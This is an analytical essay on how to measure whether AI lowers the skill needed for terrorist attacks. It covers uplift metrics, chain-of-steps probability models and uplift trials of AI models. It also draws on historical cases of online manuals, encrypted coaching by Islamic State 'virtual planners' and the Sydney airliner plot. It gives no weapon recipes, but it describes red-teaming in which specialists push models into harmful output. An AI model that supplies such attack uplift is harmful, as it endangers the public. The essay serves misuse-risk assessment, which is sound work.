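# Measuring Whether AI Lowers the Skill Floor for Violent Non-State Actors

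## What a skill floor is and how a change in it is measured

A violent non-state actor is a person or group that uses violence for a cause without being part of a government. The term covers lone attackers, small cells, militias, and insurgent armies that control territory. Most would like to do more harm than they manage, but they lack the money, materials, nerve or skill, or the police stop them. AI might supply some of the missing skill, since a chatbot that can teach chemistry to a student can in principle teach it to someone planning an attack. Several AI companies now test their models for this kind of help, as Righetti notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025).

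The skill floor is the least skill that gives someone a given chance of carrying out a given attack. The common claim that AI lowers this floor means little without a specified attack and chance of success. Driving a vehicle into a crowd takes almost no training, while making a chemical weapon takes a good deal. For either attack, a one-in-a-hundred chance of success requires less skill than an even chance.

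Whether the skill floor has dropped can depend on the chance of success used to define it. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimates the effect of a hypothetical AI system that coaches people through laboratory work on a lone attacker who tries to start an epidemic. Without the coach, Righetti supposes, about 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could make a virus, and about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. With the coach, the figures rise to 40% and 11%. The floor therefore drops from the doctorate to the bachelor's degree if it is set at a 10% chance of success, but stays at the doctorate if it is set at 15%, even though people with a bachelor's degree have become eleven times likelier to succeed.

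Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than comparable people do without it. The baseline is what people achieve without AI, usually with ordinary internet access. A curve on a graph can show how the chance of success (vertical axis) rises with skill (horizontal axis). If AI helps, it raises the curve. Uplift is the vertical gap between the curves with and without AI at a given level of skill, and the fall in the skill floor is the horizontal gap at a given chance of success. Experiments mostly measure the vertical gap, because researchers can recruit many people with similar training far more easily than people at every level of training. To estimate the fall in the floor, they need a further comparison, typically between novices (people with little or no training in the field) who have AI and experts (people with professional training in it) who do not.

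Not everyone uses the word "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, Britain's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for the change from one version of a model to the next. The word also suggests a gain, but a model that confidently gives wrong advice can leave people worse off. Under the guidelines, a sound result should state how much access to a particular AI changed a particular outcome, with what margin of error, in what population, compared with what alternative, and over what period, and a claim that can't be stated this way is usually too strong.

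### Ability, damage and willingness

A lower skill floor increases the number of people able to attack. A technology can also increase the damage done by people who could already attack, or change how many people try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) similarly divides risk into how often attackers start a given sequence of events, how likely they are to complete it, and how much harm results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends using expected harm as the common measure for misuse and separating the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway.

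A rise in recorded deaths from attacks reflects a lower skill floor only if it comes from new attackers who previously lacked the ability. Deaths could also rise because practised attackers now do more harm, or because many imitators attack without any new ability.

The risk of an attack can also rise by a different factor than the number of people able to carry one out. In Righetti's scenario, where the AI system helps with planning as well as laboratory work, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold. The yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, roughly sevenfold. The risk rises less because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are much less likely to try, even after doubling the share of them who would try once AI is available. The probability estimates are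 uncertain, with overlapping 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and 0.15% to 13% with it.

### Why a correct answer is not uplift

A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question does not change what a person can do if a search engine would give them the same answer just as quickly. Alarm about chatbots is often based on transcripts in which a model answers such a question.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) builds this point into a framework for judging open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such a model, so its maker can no longer enforce safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. An assessor using the framework first establishes the risk and the defences that exist without the model, then counts only the risk the model adds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro,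 Song et al., 2026) makes a related criticism of red-teaming, in which specialists try to get a model to produce harmful output. The exercise usually ends once the model produces that output, so it doesn't test whether a user could have acted on it or got as far with a web search.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. In it, 527 participants, most with a little relevant scientific background, wrote plans for imaginary mass-casualty attacks or nuclear smuggling. Some used an unreleased model and others had only a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which were which. They rated 69% of the model-assisted work on chemical attacks, and 68% of that on radiological attacks, as showing instruction at expert level or better. Although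 these shares were nearly the same, only the radiological plans were materially better than the search-engine plans. "Material" meant a statistically reliable gain of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of earlier ones. A finding of no material uplift therefore doesn't rule out a small one, and the chemical plans came close to that threshold on operational matters.

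Comparing AI with search can also understate how much AI helps, because a novice may fail to find a fact that is on the internet, recognise it or connect it with other facts. Researchers therefore have to observe what people achieve with a search engine, rather than infer the baseline from what a perfect searcher might find. Vaccaro and colleagues would also test the AI alone, to distinguish people who work with a model from people who only pass on its output. An answer that is new to the user may still be useless if the hard part is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice or a teacher and is hard to put in writing.

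### Ratio and difference

Suppose 4% of novices complete a task with a search engine and 6% complete it with AI. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, here 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference. The absolute difference is the rate with AI minus the rate without it, here 2 percentage points. A newspaper could accurately report this result as "50% more likely to succeed" or "two more successes in every hundred", and the two phrases would give readers different impressions.

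The absolute difference gives the number of extra successes. If a thousand such people try, 60 succeed instead of 40. The ratio is easier to compare across tasks that are scored differently, which is one reason Vaccaro and colleagues prefer it, but it can mislead when the baseline is very high or very low. With a baseline of 80%, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25, however good the AI is. With a baseline of zero, any success with the AI makes the ratio infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a wholly new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That seems right if the true baseline is zero, but a small comparison group with no successes is weak evidence that it is.

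The two measures can rank the same groups differently. In Righetti's laboratory estimates, graduates gain 10 points and people with doctorates gain 20, but the ratio is 11 for graduates and 2 for those with doctorates.

### The chain model

An attacker has to get through a series of steps, and failure at any of them ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of success for the whole attack is the product of the chances at each step:

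P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a hypothetical attack requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises the chance of success on one step from 50% to 90%, the attack succeeds 5.6% of the time (0.9 × 0.5⁴). The risk ratio is 1.8, and the absolute difference is 2.5 percentage points.

If another of the five steps has a 2% chance of success instead of 50%, the attack succeeds 0.125% of the time without AI and 0.225% of the time with the same help as before. The ratio is still 1.8, because the steps that AI doesn't affect cancel out of the division. But the absolute difference falls from 2.5 percentage points to 0.1, so the help produces one extra success per thousand attempts instead of 25.

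Even a well-run trial of a single step cannot show how much more likely a whole attack has become in absolute terms without some information about the other steps. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that a study's definition of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk.

The effect of AI help depends as much on which step it reaches as on how large the help is. If AI had raised the 2% step to 20% and left the rest unchanged, the attack would have become ten times as likely. Help with several steps compounds. In the original chain, raising two steps to 90% instead of one brings the total to 10.1%, which is 1.8 × 1.8, or about 3.2, times the chance without AI.

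An attacker who fails may try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 27% with the 3.1% chain and 44% with the 5.6% chain. An attacker needs 22 attempts for an even chance without the AI and 12 with it. If the chain includes the 2% step, those numbers rise to 555 and 308, and few people would have time for that many. The formula also assumes that failure has no consequences. If one failed attempt in five ends in arrest, an attacker who keeps trying until success or arrest succeeds only 14% of the time without AI and 23% with it.

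The same formula applies when many people try once each. Suppose 200 people separately attempt the attack with the 2% step. Each person is very unlikely to succeed, but the chance that at least one does is 22% without AI and 36% with it.

### Many weak actors and a few strong ones

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares the biological risk from the large number of actors with few resources to the risk from the small number with many. In its model, an actor must complete a chain of steps. The chance of success at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest to close to one for the strongest. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. If an attack does happen, a strong actor is still the likely perpetrator. As steps are removed, however, weak actors quickly become the more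 likely perpetrators.

In an invented example, 1,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance of succeeding at each step, 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once. With five steps, the expected number of successes is 5.9 for the strong and 2.4 for the weak. With four steps, it is 6.6 for the strong and 8.1 for the weak, and with two steps, 8.1 and 90. A strong actor is three times as likely to succeed at each step, and so 243 times as likely to complete five steps but only nine times as likely to complete two, while the weak outnumber the strong a hundred to one throughout. A tool that makes one step trivial for everybody in effect removes that step, and the weak gain most.

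Because the curve is S-shaped, a fixed amount of extra power gives the most uplift to people in the middle. People at the bottom remain far from succeeding even with it, and people at the top hardly needed it.

Righetti's estimates show the same shift towards weaker actors. Multiplying the central figures for each group's size, laboratory skill and willingness to try gives the expected number of attempts by capable people. People with doctorates account for slightly more than half of these attempts without AI and about a tenth with the AI coach.

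This changes if one step is far harder than the others, because Sandberg and Nelson found that actors are then limited mainly by that step. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that biology has such a step. Montague reasons that nobody can calculate how a novel organism would spread, and that finding out takes slow, expensive testing that is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. Actors with few resources fail at this step, and on Montague's account AI does not get them past it because they lack real-world data. Montague does not measure those multiples, and the argument covers only novel agents that could cause a global catastrophe. The experts whom Righetti interviewed about lone attackers mostly saw no single technical step that would block every attempt. They described several imperfect layers of defence,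 where losing more than one has a multiplying effect. How much AI help matters depends heavily on which description fits the attack.

Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since written that the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by almauroni, quotes the passage.

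### Where the chain model fails

In practice, the steps are not independent, because a patient, careful person tends to do well at all of them. Righetti allows for this by treating perseverance as a trait that raises the chance of success both in the laboratory and in the operation around it. The effect can be large. Suppose that half of all attackers have an 80% chance at each of five steps and the other half have a 20% chance. The average at every step is 50%, as in the worked example, but 16.4% of attempts succeed instead of 3.1%, and nearly all the successes come from the first half. Measuring each step on a different group of people and multiplying the averages would therefore underestimate the overall success rate.

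Improving the odds of success at one step can also reduce them at another. A skilled recruit makes the technical work more likely to succeed but is one more person who might talk to the police.

The model also describes a single actor who must master every step, but many attackers buy a finished component or hand the difficult part to an associate. Others rely on a "virtual planner", the term in the literature for an experienced member of a group who guides a distant attacker by private messages. Money or contacts then substitute for skill, so AI help with that step adds little for anyone who has them, though it could add a lot for an isolated person who has neither.

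An attacker who finds one weapon too difficult can switch to a simpler one, so a low chance of success on the hardest route is weak evidence about whether that person will hurt anyone.

Some of the evidence comes from randomized controlled trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without AI help. If the two groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to that help.

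| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Record of earlier technologies | Did easier access to information, guidance or equipment change who attacked, how often and with what effect? |
| Histories of groups that tried to make chemical or biological weapons | Which steps stopped people who had the will and the money? |
| Tests of AI models | What dangerous knowledge does a model have, and which requests does it refuse? |
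| Randomized controlled trials | How much better do people do at a particular task with AI than without it? |
| Plots in which attackers used AI | What did they use it for, and could they have managed without it? |
| Interviews and company records on armed groups | Which groups use AI, and for what work? |

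## What the internet changed for people planning attacks

The internet is the closest precedent for AI as a source of instruction. From the 1990s, it gave anyone with a connection access to manuals that had circulated on paper or inside training camps. If a lack of instructions was what held unskilled people back, more of them should have managed difficult attacks once the manuals were online.

The internet can also affect attacks without changing anyone's skill, by helping people choose a target, putting them in contact with a group, or persuading them to attack. In May 2010 Roshonara Choudhry stabbed and seriously injured the British MP Stephen Timms, and told police that a YouTube video had convinced her she had a duty to fight. Stabbing someone takes no instruction, so if the video contributed to the attack, it did so by making her willing to carry it out.

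Gill, Corner and colleagues (2017), in *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, separated these uses for 223 terrorists who, between 1990 and 2014, were convicted in British courts or died carrying out an attack in the United Kingdom. They left out Irish republicans, whose online activity the press rarely reported. Two coders read the news reports, court documents and other public sources on each person. Where the coders disagreed, they rechecked the sources and gave court transcripts more weight than newspapers.

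| Use of the internet | Share of the 223 offenders |
|---|---|
| Learning about some aspect of the intended activity | 54% |
| Preparing an attack | 32% |
| Communicating with other radicals | 29% |
| Deciding on violence after seeing something online | 14% |
| Getting past an obstacle in planning an attack | 10% |
| Choosing a target | 9% |
| Trying to recruit others | 9% |

The 54% covers more than attack skills, because half of the offenders had raised money, spread propaganda or given other support rather than planned an attack. The 32% figure, for offenders who used online material to prepare an attack, is more relevant to skill. If all of these offenders were among the half who planned attacks, about two-thirds of the planners used online material this way. The true shares are probably higher, because the coders recorded "no" whenever they found no evidence of the behavior.

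### What was online

In *The Internet*, Stenersen (2008) surveyed the training material on jihadist websites for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The largest collection held about 300 Arabic documents, or some 10,000 pages, in late 2004, and its visitor counter had passed 390,000 by April 2007. Almost all the material came from open sources such as US Army field manuals, though some texts drew on notes from camps in Afghanistan.

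Online instructional material varied in quality. Enthusiasts compiled manuals on subjects they didn't understand, and their readers seldom knew enough to correct them. The problem was worst in manuals on biological and nuclear weapons. One forum member produced a nuclear manual of nearly 800 pages after, by their own account, two years of study on the internet. The better instructional videos came from established armed groups, mostly the Lebanese organisation Hizballah, but some were aimed at trained viewers. A forum member complained that one was "for those with advanced skills".

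A beginner who got stuck could ask for help on a discussion forum. Stenersen analysed 764 threads from the training section of one large forum and found that explosives and conventional weapons were the most common topics. But the people who answered questions mostly seemed to have little or no practical experience. Experienced militants had reason to stay away because they knew intelligence agencies read the forums. One instructor promised to cover only material the enemy had known for more than 20 years. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions competently is a better tutor than these forums were, so even if online manuals had a weak effect, AI's effect could be stronger.

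Stenersen found only one al-Qaeda affiliate that had tried systematically to train followers over the internet. That affiliate, al-Qaeda on the Arabian Peninsula, published 22 issues of a training magazine in 2004, after Saudi security forces had made ordinary training difficult. The group encouraged readers to practise at home and then form their own cells. Stenersen did not investigate whether any of them succeeded.

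Evidence that attackers read such material is easier to find than evidence that it helped them. The cell that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004, killing 191 people, had downloaded a 19-part online training course. Stenersen doubts that the course made much difference, because it was one of many documents on the cell's computer and the members had other sources of training. Stenersen concluded that the internet was closer to a "pre-school of jihad" than to a university. Petter Nesser, a colleague who studied how jihadist cells in Europe had trained since the late 1990s, found only one possible case of a cell that developed its abilities entirely online.

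### Written technique and practical skill

*Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) offers an explanation for this pattern. Kenney distinguishes technical knowledge, which can be written down as a series of steps, from practical knowledge, which covers tacit knowledge and knowing how to live unnoticed in the country under attack. Kenney argues that the internet is good for spreading technical knowledge but poor for spreading practical knowledge.

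In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), Kenney concludes that militants learned to plan and carry out attacks mostly through hands-on training from other militants. Kenney based this conclusion on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain. He interviewed militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officials, and read court records.

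The cases show several things that a manual could not supply. Two veterans of al-Qaeda's camps, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were meant to fly planes in the attacks of 11 September 2001. They struggled to learn English or even rent a flat in California, and al-Qaeda gave the role to men who had lived in Germany for years. The Madrid bombers had spent years in Spain, and some had trafficked drugs. Their criminal contacts led them to a former miner who gave them access to explosives. Because these contacts spared the cell much of the work of making a bomb, the Madrid attack is poor evidence about whether people can learn to make one from a manual.

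Kenney's main comparison is between two plots in Britain. In July 2005, four men killed themselves and 52 others on London's transport network. Two of them had trained in Pakistan, and all four knew Britain well. Two years later, two well-educated men tried to set off car bombs in London and then drove a burning vehicle into Glasgow airport. They had researched bomb-making and bought some of the components online. The London bombs failed, and the only person to die at Glasgow was one of the attackers.

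Gill and colleagues use this plot to illustrate how offenders got past an obstacle with online help. Their category evidently covers anyone who looked for a solution online, whether or not it worked.

The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, by contrast, makes it plausible that online instructions are sometimes enough for a deadly attack, though it doesn't show how often. Two brothers killed three people with homemade bombs, and the surviving brother told investigators that they had learned how to make them from an al-Qaeda magazine published online. However, prosecutors argued in a court filing the following year that the brothers would have had difficulty making the devices without training or help, but they never charged anyone with providing it.

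Practice is also risky, because testing a device or firing a weapon may attract the attention of neighbours or the police. But someone who doesn't practise makes mistakes that Kenney thinks alert officers can spot. Some trainers let students fire weapons or detonate bombs only on the last day, which kept the training secret but left students little chance to improve. Better instructions help only to the extent that they reduce the amount of practice a person needs.

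Kenney's account seems right about why beginners so often fail when they work from a manual. It is weaker as a measure of the internet's effect, because the 2005 and 2007 attackers differed in much more than their training, and all the cases involve Islamist militants before 2010. Later groups could also coach people by private message, which is different from giving them a manual.

### Who learned online

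Online instructions do not seem to have replaced training from other people. Gill and colleagues found that the odds of having learned online were 4.39 times as high for offenders who took part in face-to-face network activity as for those who did not. Among people who plotted an attack, those who had been to a training camp were also more likely to have learned online. Gill and colleagues suggest that plotters used the internet and personal contact for different tasks, for example getting technical details online and discussing in person whether an attack was justified.

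The coders entered "no" when information was missing, which could have produced some of this link. Long newspaper articles about a notorious plotter may mention both web searches and meetings, while a short article about a minor offender may mention neither. Online learning and personal contact would then be correlated in the data even if they were unrelated in reality.

Online learning was also more common among people with harder plans. Plotters who chose an improvised explosive device had 3.34 times the odds of having learned online compared with other plotters, and those who chose a government target over a civilian one had 4.50 times the odds. Gill and colleagues describe these results as "times more likely", which overstates them. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Of those who plotted against a government target, 83% had learned online,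 so their odds were 0.83 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.9. Dividing by 4.50 gives odds of about 1.1 for the comparison group, so roughly 52% of that group had learned online. Those who plotted against a government target were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to have learned online.

The association also does not mean that the internet made harder attacks possible, because someone who has already chosen a bomb has more to look up than someone who has chosen a knife. Gill and colleagues think the plan creates the need to search. They also suggest that lone attackers go online because they have no group to learn from, but their article is inconsistent about whether lone attackers were more likely to learn online. In the results, lone attackers had 2.64 times the odds of online learning that cell members had, while the abstract lists acting in a cell among the factors associated with more online learning.

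*Identifying distinct types of internet use* (Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, 2025) used confidential risk assessments that psychologists and probation officers had written about 377 people convicted of terrorism-related offences in England and Wales. Of those who used the internet mainly to learn about targets or attack methods, 86% had planned or committed an attack, compared with 30% of those who only read about ideology and 21% of those who spread propaganda or talked with sympathisers. Assessors also rated the people who looked up targets or methods as more capable than those who spread propaganda or talked with sympathisers, though not reliably more capable than those who only read about ideology.

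The 86% figure is based on only 33 people. Another 48 had also looked up tactics, but the researchers counted them in the group that spread propaganda or talked with sympathisers, because they had done that too. A court might also use searches about targets and methods as evidence to convict someone of planning an attack, so a strong association is unsurprising. Schumann and colleagues reject a causal reading of their results. They excluded everyone with no recorded online activity, so their data can't be used to compare attackers who used the internet with attackers who didn't.

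### Lone attackers before and after

Lone attackers should show the effect most clearly, since they have no trainer. *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America* (Hamm and Spaaij, 2015) compiles every known American case from 1940 to 2013. It compares 38 attackers from before 2001 with 45 from 2001 onwards, excluding 15 cases from the later period in which the plotter had been dealing with undercover agents or informants.

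Instructions ought to matter most for bombing. Lone bombers killed or wounded 234 people in the earlier period and six in the later one, even though manuals had become far easier to find. The drop partly reflects a single attack, the 1996 Atlanta Olympics bombing, which injured more than a hundred people. Hamm and Spaaij suggest that tighter controls on bomb-making materials after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing may explain the fall, while looser gun laws made firearms more attractive.

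Whether lone attacks became worse overall depends on the measure used. Hamm and Spaaij conclude that their lethality was not rising, and they note that no decade had more victims than the 1990s. But their earlier period lasted 61 years and their later one 13, and between the two, deaths rose from 1.6 to 4.2 a year and attacks from 2.8 to 3.5 a year. Those rates fit the headline of PBS's *Lone Wolf Attacks Are Becoming More Common and More Deadly*, a later report that drew on the same researchers. The shift towards guns makes greater technical skill an unlikely explanation for any increase. Hamm and Spaaij also divided their cases at the attacks of 11 September 2001, which changed American policing and politics at about the time internet access was spreading.

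In *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet*, Gill studied 111 lone attackers from 1990 to 2014, a period that covers the spread of the internet. They increasingly learned and communicated online, but yearly lone-attacker activity did not rise as the internet grew. Those who were active online were also much less successful in carrying out attacks and caused fewer casualties.

Gill thinks that people planning attacks often go online because they lack some ability. If so, they would have done badly anyway, and their failures don't show that the internet made them less capable. Online activity also leaves traces. Schumann and colleagues cite a study by Joe Whittaker in which American supporters of Islamic State who used the internet to plan, spread propaganda or contact sympathisers were more likely to be known to the security services or to be arrested. The internet could therefore have improved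 people's technical chances of success while making them easier to catch.

### Why use is weak evidence of effect

In Gill and colleagues' data, the share of offenders who learned online rose to 76% from 2012 onwards. They call the rise "perhaps unsurprising" because nearly everybody began to look things up online over the same years. The number of offenders did not grow much from year to year.

Suppose that 10% of would-be attackers search for instructions online. If searching has no effect, about 10% of successful attackers will have searched. If it doubles the chance of success, 18% will have. Now suppose that 90% search. The share among successful attackers will be 90% if searching has no effect and 95% if it doubles the chance of success. In a set of 223 successful attackers, that is a difference of about ten people, which a few incomplete records could hide. As a technology becomes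 more widespread, its effect becomes harder to estimate from how often it appears in case files, even if the effect is large. The same problem applies to AI in recent case files.

The files also leave out most people who read a manual, found it too difficult and gave up, and most who were never caught. If half of all plotters search online, and searching doesn't improve their ability but doubles their risk of conviction from 20% to 40%, two-thirds of convicted plotters will have searched. An analyst who saw only the convictions might take this as evidence that using the internet leads people to terrorism.

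Changes in the law can also alter who appears in a sample of convicted people. Among the people Schumann and colleagues studied, 55% of those sentenced in 2007–2009 had spread propaganda or talked with sympathisers online, compared with 86% of those sentenced in 2019–2021. The increase is probably due in part to the Terrorism Act 2006, which made spreading terrorist material an offence and so brought more such people before the courts. Ideologies and police methods changed over the same years, and any of these changes could hide an effect of the internet or be mistaken for one.

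None of these studies makes the comparison needed to isolate the effect of internet access. That comparison would start with people who wanted to carry out an attack, including those who failed or gave up, and record their training and the kind of attack they attempted. It would cover places that got internet access at different times for reasons unrelated to political violence, so that changes affecting all of them at once would not distort the result. It would then check whether untrained people completed difficult attacks more often after access arrived than similar people did in places still without it.

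Difficult attacks by untrained people are so rare that even a study comparing their numbers before and after the internet arrived might not show whether it had an effect. Suppose a country had five such attacks in the decade before and ten in the decade after. If the underlying rate had not changed, ten or more of the 15 attacks would still fall in the later decade about 15% of the time.

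## What encrypted messaging changed

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. Older chat apps encrypted messages only as far as the company's servers, where the company could read them and pass them to police who had a court order. With end-to-end encryption, the company never has the readable text. It can usually still tell police who sent messages to whom, as Graham notes in *How Terrorists Use Encryption* (2016). Because the text is readable on both phones, police can also get it by seizing an unlocked phone, planting spyware or joining the conversation under a false name.

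Encrypted messaging hides planning from the police, which makes it safer for plotters to coordinate. It affects skill indirectly. Encryption doesn't itself teach anyone how to carry out an attack, but encrypted apps gave experienced militants, who had avoided the monitored forums, a safer way to teach a beginner in another country.

### What remote coaches did

Islamic State, which ruled large parts of Syria and Iraq from 2014, made heavy use of remote coaches. *ISIL's Virtual Planners* (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, 2017) describes how the group assigned coaches to countries whose languages they spoke and where some still had contacts. A coach helped a supporter choose a target, method and date, talked through doubts, and made sure Islamic State could claim the attack afterwards. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman argue that coaching made lone attackers more dangerous than the "bungling wannabes"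 of a decade earlier, and that without end-to-end encryption the authorities would have stopped practically every coached plot. They support these claims with individual cases and do not count successes and failures.

Much of the coaching had little to do with skill. *The Role of Virtual Planners in the 2015 Anzac Day Terror Plot* (Zammit, 2017) sorts the instructions that a plotter in Melbourne received into four kinds: choosing targets, making tactical preparations, staying committed and getting publicity. Only the tactical instructions could have made the plotter more capable.

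Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens's *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (2017) describes similar American cases. Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker in Syria, gave an Ohio man the name and address of a soldier to kidnap and kill, discussed weapons with him, and then suggested attacking a police station. The man practised shooting at a range and reported back to Hussain, who encouraged him. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens found that coaches directed attacks less often than they encouraged people and introduced them to other militants.

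### The record of coached plots

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens counted coached plots in the United States from court filings and interviews. Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal counted European plots in which Islamic State members gave instructions online (*Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, 2016), and Zammit added a count for Australia (*Islamic State's Virtually Planned Terror Plots*, 2018).

| Place and period | Islamic State plots and attacks | With remote coaching |
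|---|---|---|
| United States, March 2014 to March 2017 | 38 | 8 (21%) |
| Europe, January 2014 to October 2016 | 38 | 16 (42%) |
| Australia, January 2014 to December 2017 | 19 | 5 (26%) |

The European figure excludes three plots that combined online instruction with returning fighters. The American figure is on the high side because it counts any plot in which someone exchanged messages with a coach. In one case, the known exchange was mainly a request for religious approval and Hussain's reply asking for a video.

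Only one of the eight American plots reached its target. In May 2015 two men with assault rifles attacked an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas, and died before they could get inside. In two other plots, suspects used knives to attack officers who approached them or came to search a house. The FBI had informants or undercover agents in at least three of the eight. One New York man planned a New Year's Eve attack with three accomplices who all worked for the FBI. In another case, the coach tried to find a partner for his recruit and unknowingly introduced him to an FBI informant.

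The worldwide record is also poor. *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) counted 57 remotely directed Islamic State plots between 2014 and 2020, of which 89% failed. Most of the six or so that succeeded used simple means such as knives and vehicles. Dass suggests that the plots failed because the authorities could intercept online messages and because nobody experienced was present.

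*Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (Nesser, 2024) covers both foiled plots and launched attacks by jihadists in Western Europe. About 42% of the plots became attacks, while about 11% of Dass's coached plots succeeded. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different places and years, and Nesser's includes coached plots and trained cells as well as people who acted alone. An attack that went ahead but achieved little might also count as launched in Nesser's dataset and failed in Dass's.

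Missing messages could make coaching look less successful than it was. If a coached attacker succeeds and the messages disappear, investigators may conclude that the attacker acted alone. French authorities at first made this mistake about at least two plots connected to Rachid Kassim, an Islamic State coach. But about 31 more coached successes would have to be hidden to bring Dass's success rate up to Nesser's 42%, which seems too many for missing messages alone to explain the gap. Failures may also be unevenly recorded, because a beginner who plans alone and gives up may leave no trace, while one who writes to a coach under surveillance probably will.

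Cragin and Weil (2018), in *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations*, report that coached attackers in Europe and the United States did worse than fighters whom Islamic State had trained and sent home. But measuring uplift would require comparing coached beginners with uncoached ones who attempted the same kind of attack.

*The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* (Whittaker, 2021) comes closest to that comparison. Among 231 Islamic State supporters, those who acted alone and without outside help had odds of success 2.72 times as high as everyone else's. This does not mean that help made people less capable, because only 29% of the 231 had plotted an attack, while about half had tried to join Islamic State abroad, and for them success meant arriving. Several of the lone attackers also seem to have acted on impulse, which gave the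 police little to discover.

### The Sydney plane plot

A plot in Australia shows more clearly which steps a coach could help with. In January 2017, Islamic State operatives in Syria began working with two brothers in Sydney, Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, to bomb an airliner carrying 400 people. *Operation Silves* (Zammit, 2020) reconstructs the plot from trial records. The main coach was an engineering graduate. A third Khayat brother, who was with him in Syria, vouched for the two in Sydney.

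The operatives arranged for an associate in Turkey to mail the brothers a partly built bomb. The coach then sent recorded instructions for finishing it, and Khaled Khayat sent back photographs of his progress for the coach to check. A static manual cannot give this kind of help, which seems to have worked, since the brothers assembled the bomb. Khaled had fought in the Lebanese army and worked in several manual trades, so he was not a complete beginner.

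The coach also sent a video on making explosives from raw materials. Khaled tried to follow it but gave up because he found the work too difficult and dangerous. With coaching, he completed the assembly, but he could not have reached that stage without the part sent by post.

At the airport, an airline employee objected to the amount of hand luggage, and Khaled took the bomb out of the bag. He then lied to the coach about what had happened, so the coach had to plan the next attempt using false information. Even if the bag had gone through check-in, airport screening would probably have stopped the bomb. Police later tested a replica at several airports, and the equipment detected it every time.

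The plot ran for six months before a foreign intelligence partner alerted the Australian authorities, who arrested the brothers three days later. Zammit attributes the long secrecy partly to encrypted apps and partly to the family tie, which meant the coach did not have to recruit strangers online.

### How far encryption blinded the police

On the morning of the Garland attack, one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with someone overseas, reportedly Hussain, and the FBI could not read them. In November 2015, one of the Paris attackers downloaded Telegram, an app that offers end-to-end encryption, seven hours before the attacks. French police later found the phone but recovered no Telegram messages from it. In June 2016, the CIA's director, John Brennan, asked Congress to keep looking for a way to give the authorities access to encrypted communications (NPSTC, *CIA Chief Argues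 for Encryption Solution to Help Counter ISIL Threat*, 2016).

Reading those messages may not have prevented the attacks. An undercover FBI agent had also been in contact with one of the Garland gunmen in the days before the shooting. The Paris attackers planned much of their operation face to face in safe houses, and on the night of the attacks they made ordinary calls and sent unencrypted texts from disposable phones.

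The authorities have also found ways around encryption. Hussain was advising Junead Khan on an attack against American airmen. British police tricked Khan into handing over his phone, then changed its settings before it could lock. Zammit had to remove one plot from the Australian count after a court revealed that both of the plotter's supposed overseas contacts were undercover police officers.

Police have sometimes penetrated whole services. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, and until 2021 the FBI secretly ran a similar service called ANOM. Both operations gave police millions of messages. But the customers were mostly organised criminals who paid for special phones, whereas Islamic State's coaches used free apps that ordinary people also use. Taking over a service with so many users would be much harder. Banning strong encryption would not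 solve the problem either. Graham points out that the code is public, so militants can build their own apps from it.

Whittaker's data only weakly support the idea that encryption was decisive. About 20% of the 231 supporters used end-to-end encryption, and their success rate did not differ reliably from that of the rest. With so few users, only a fairly large difference would have been detectable, and court files probably miss some of the people who hid their messages best.

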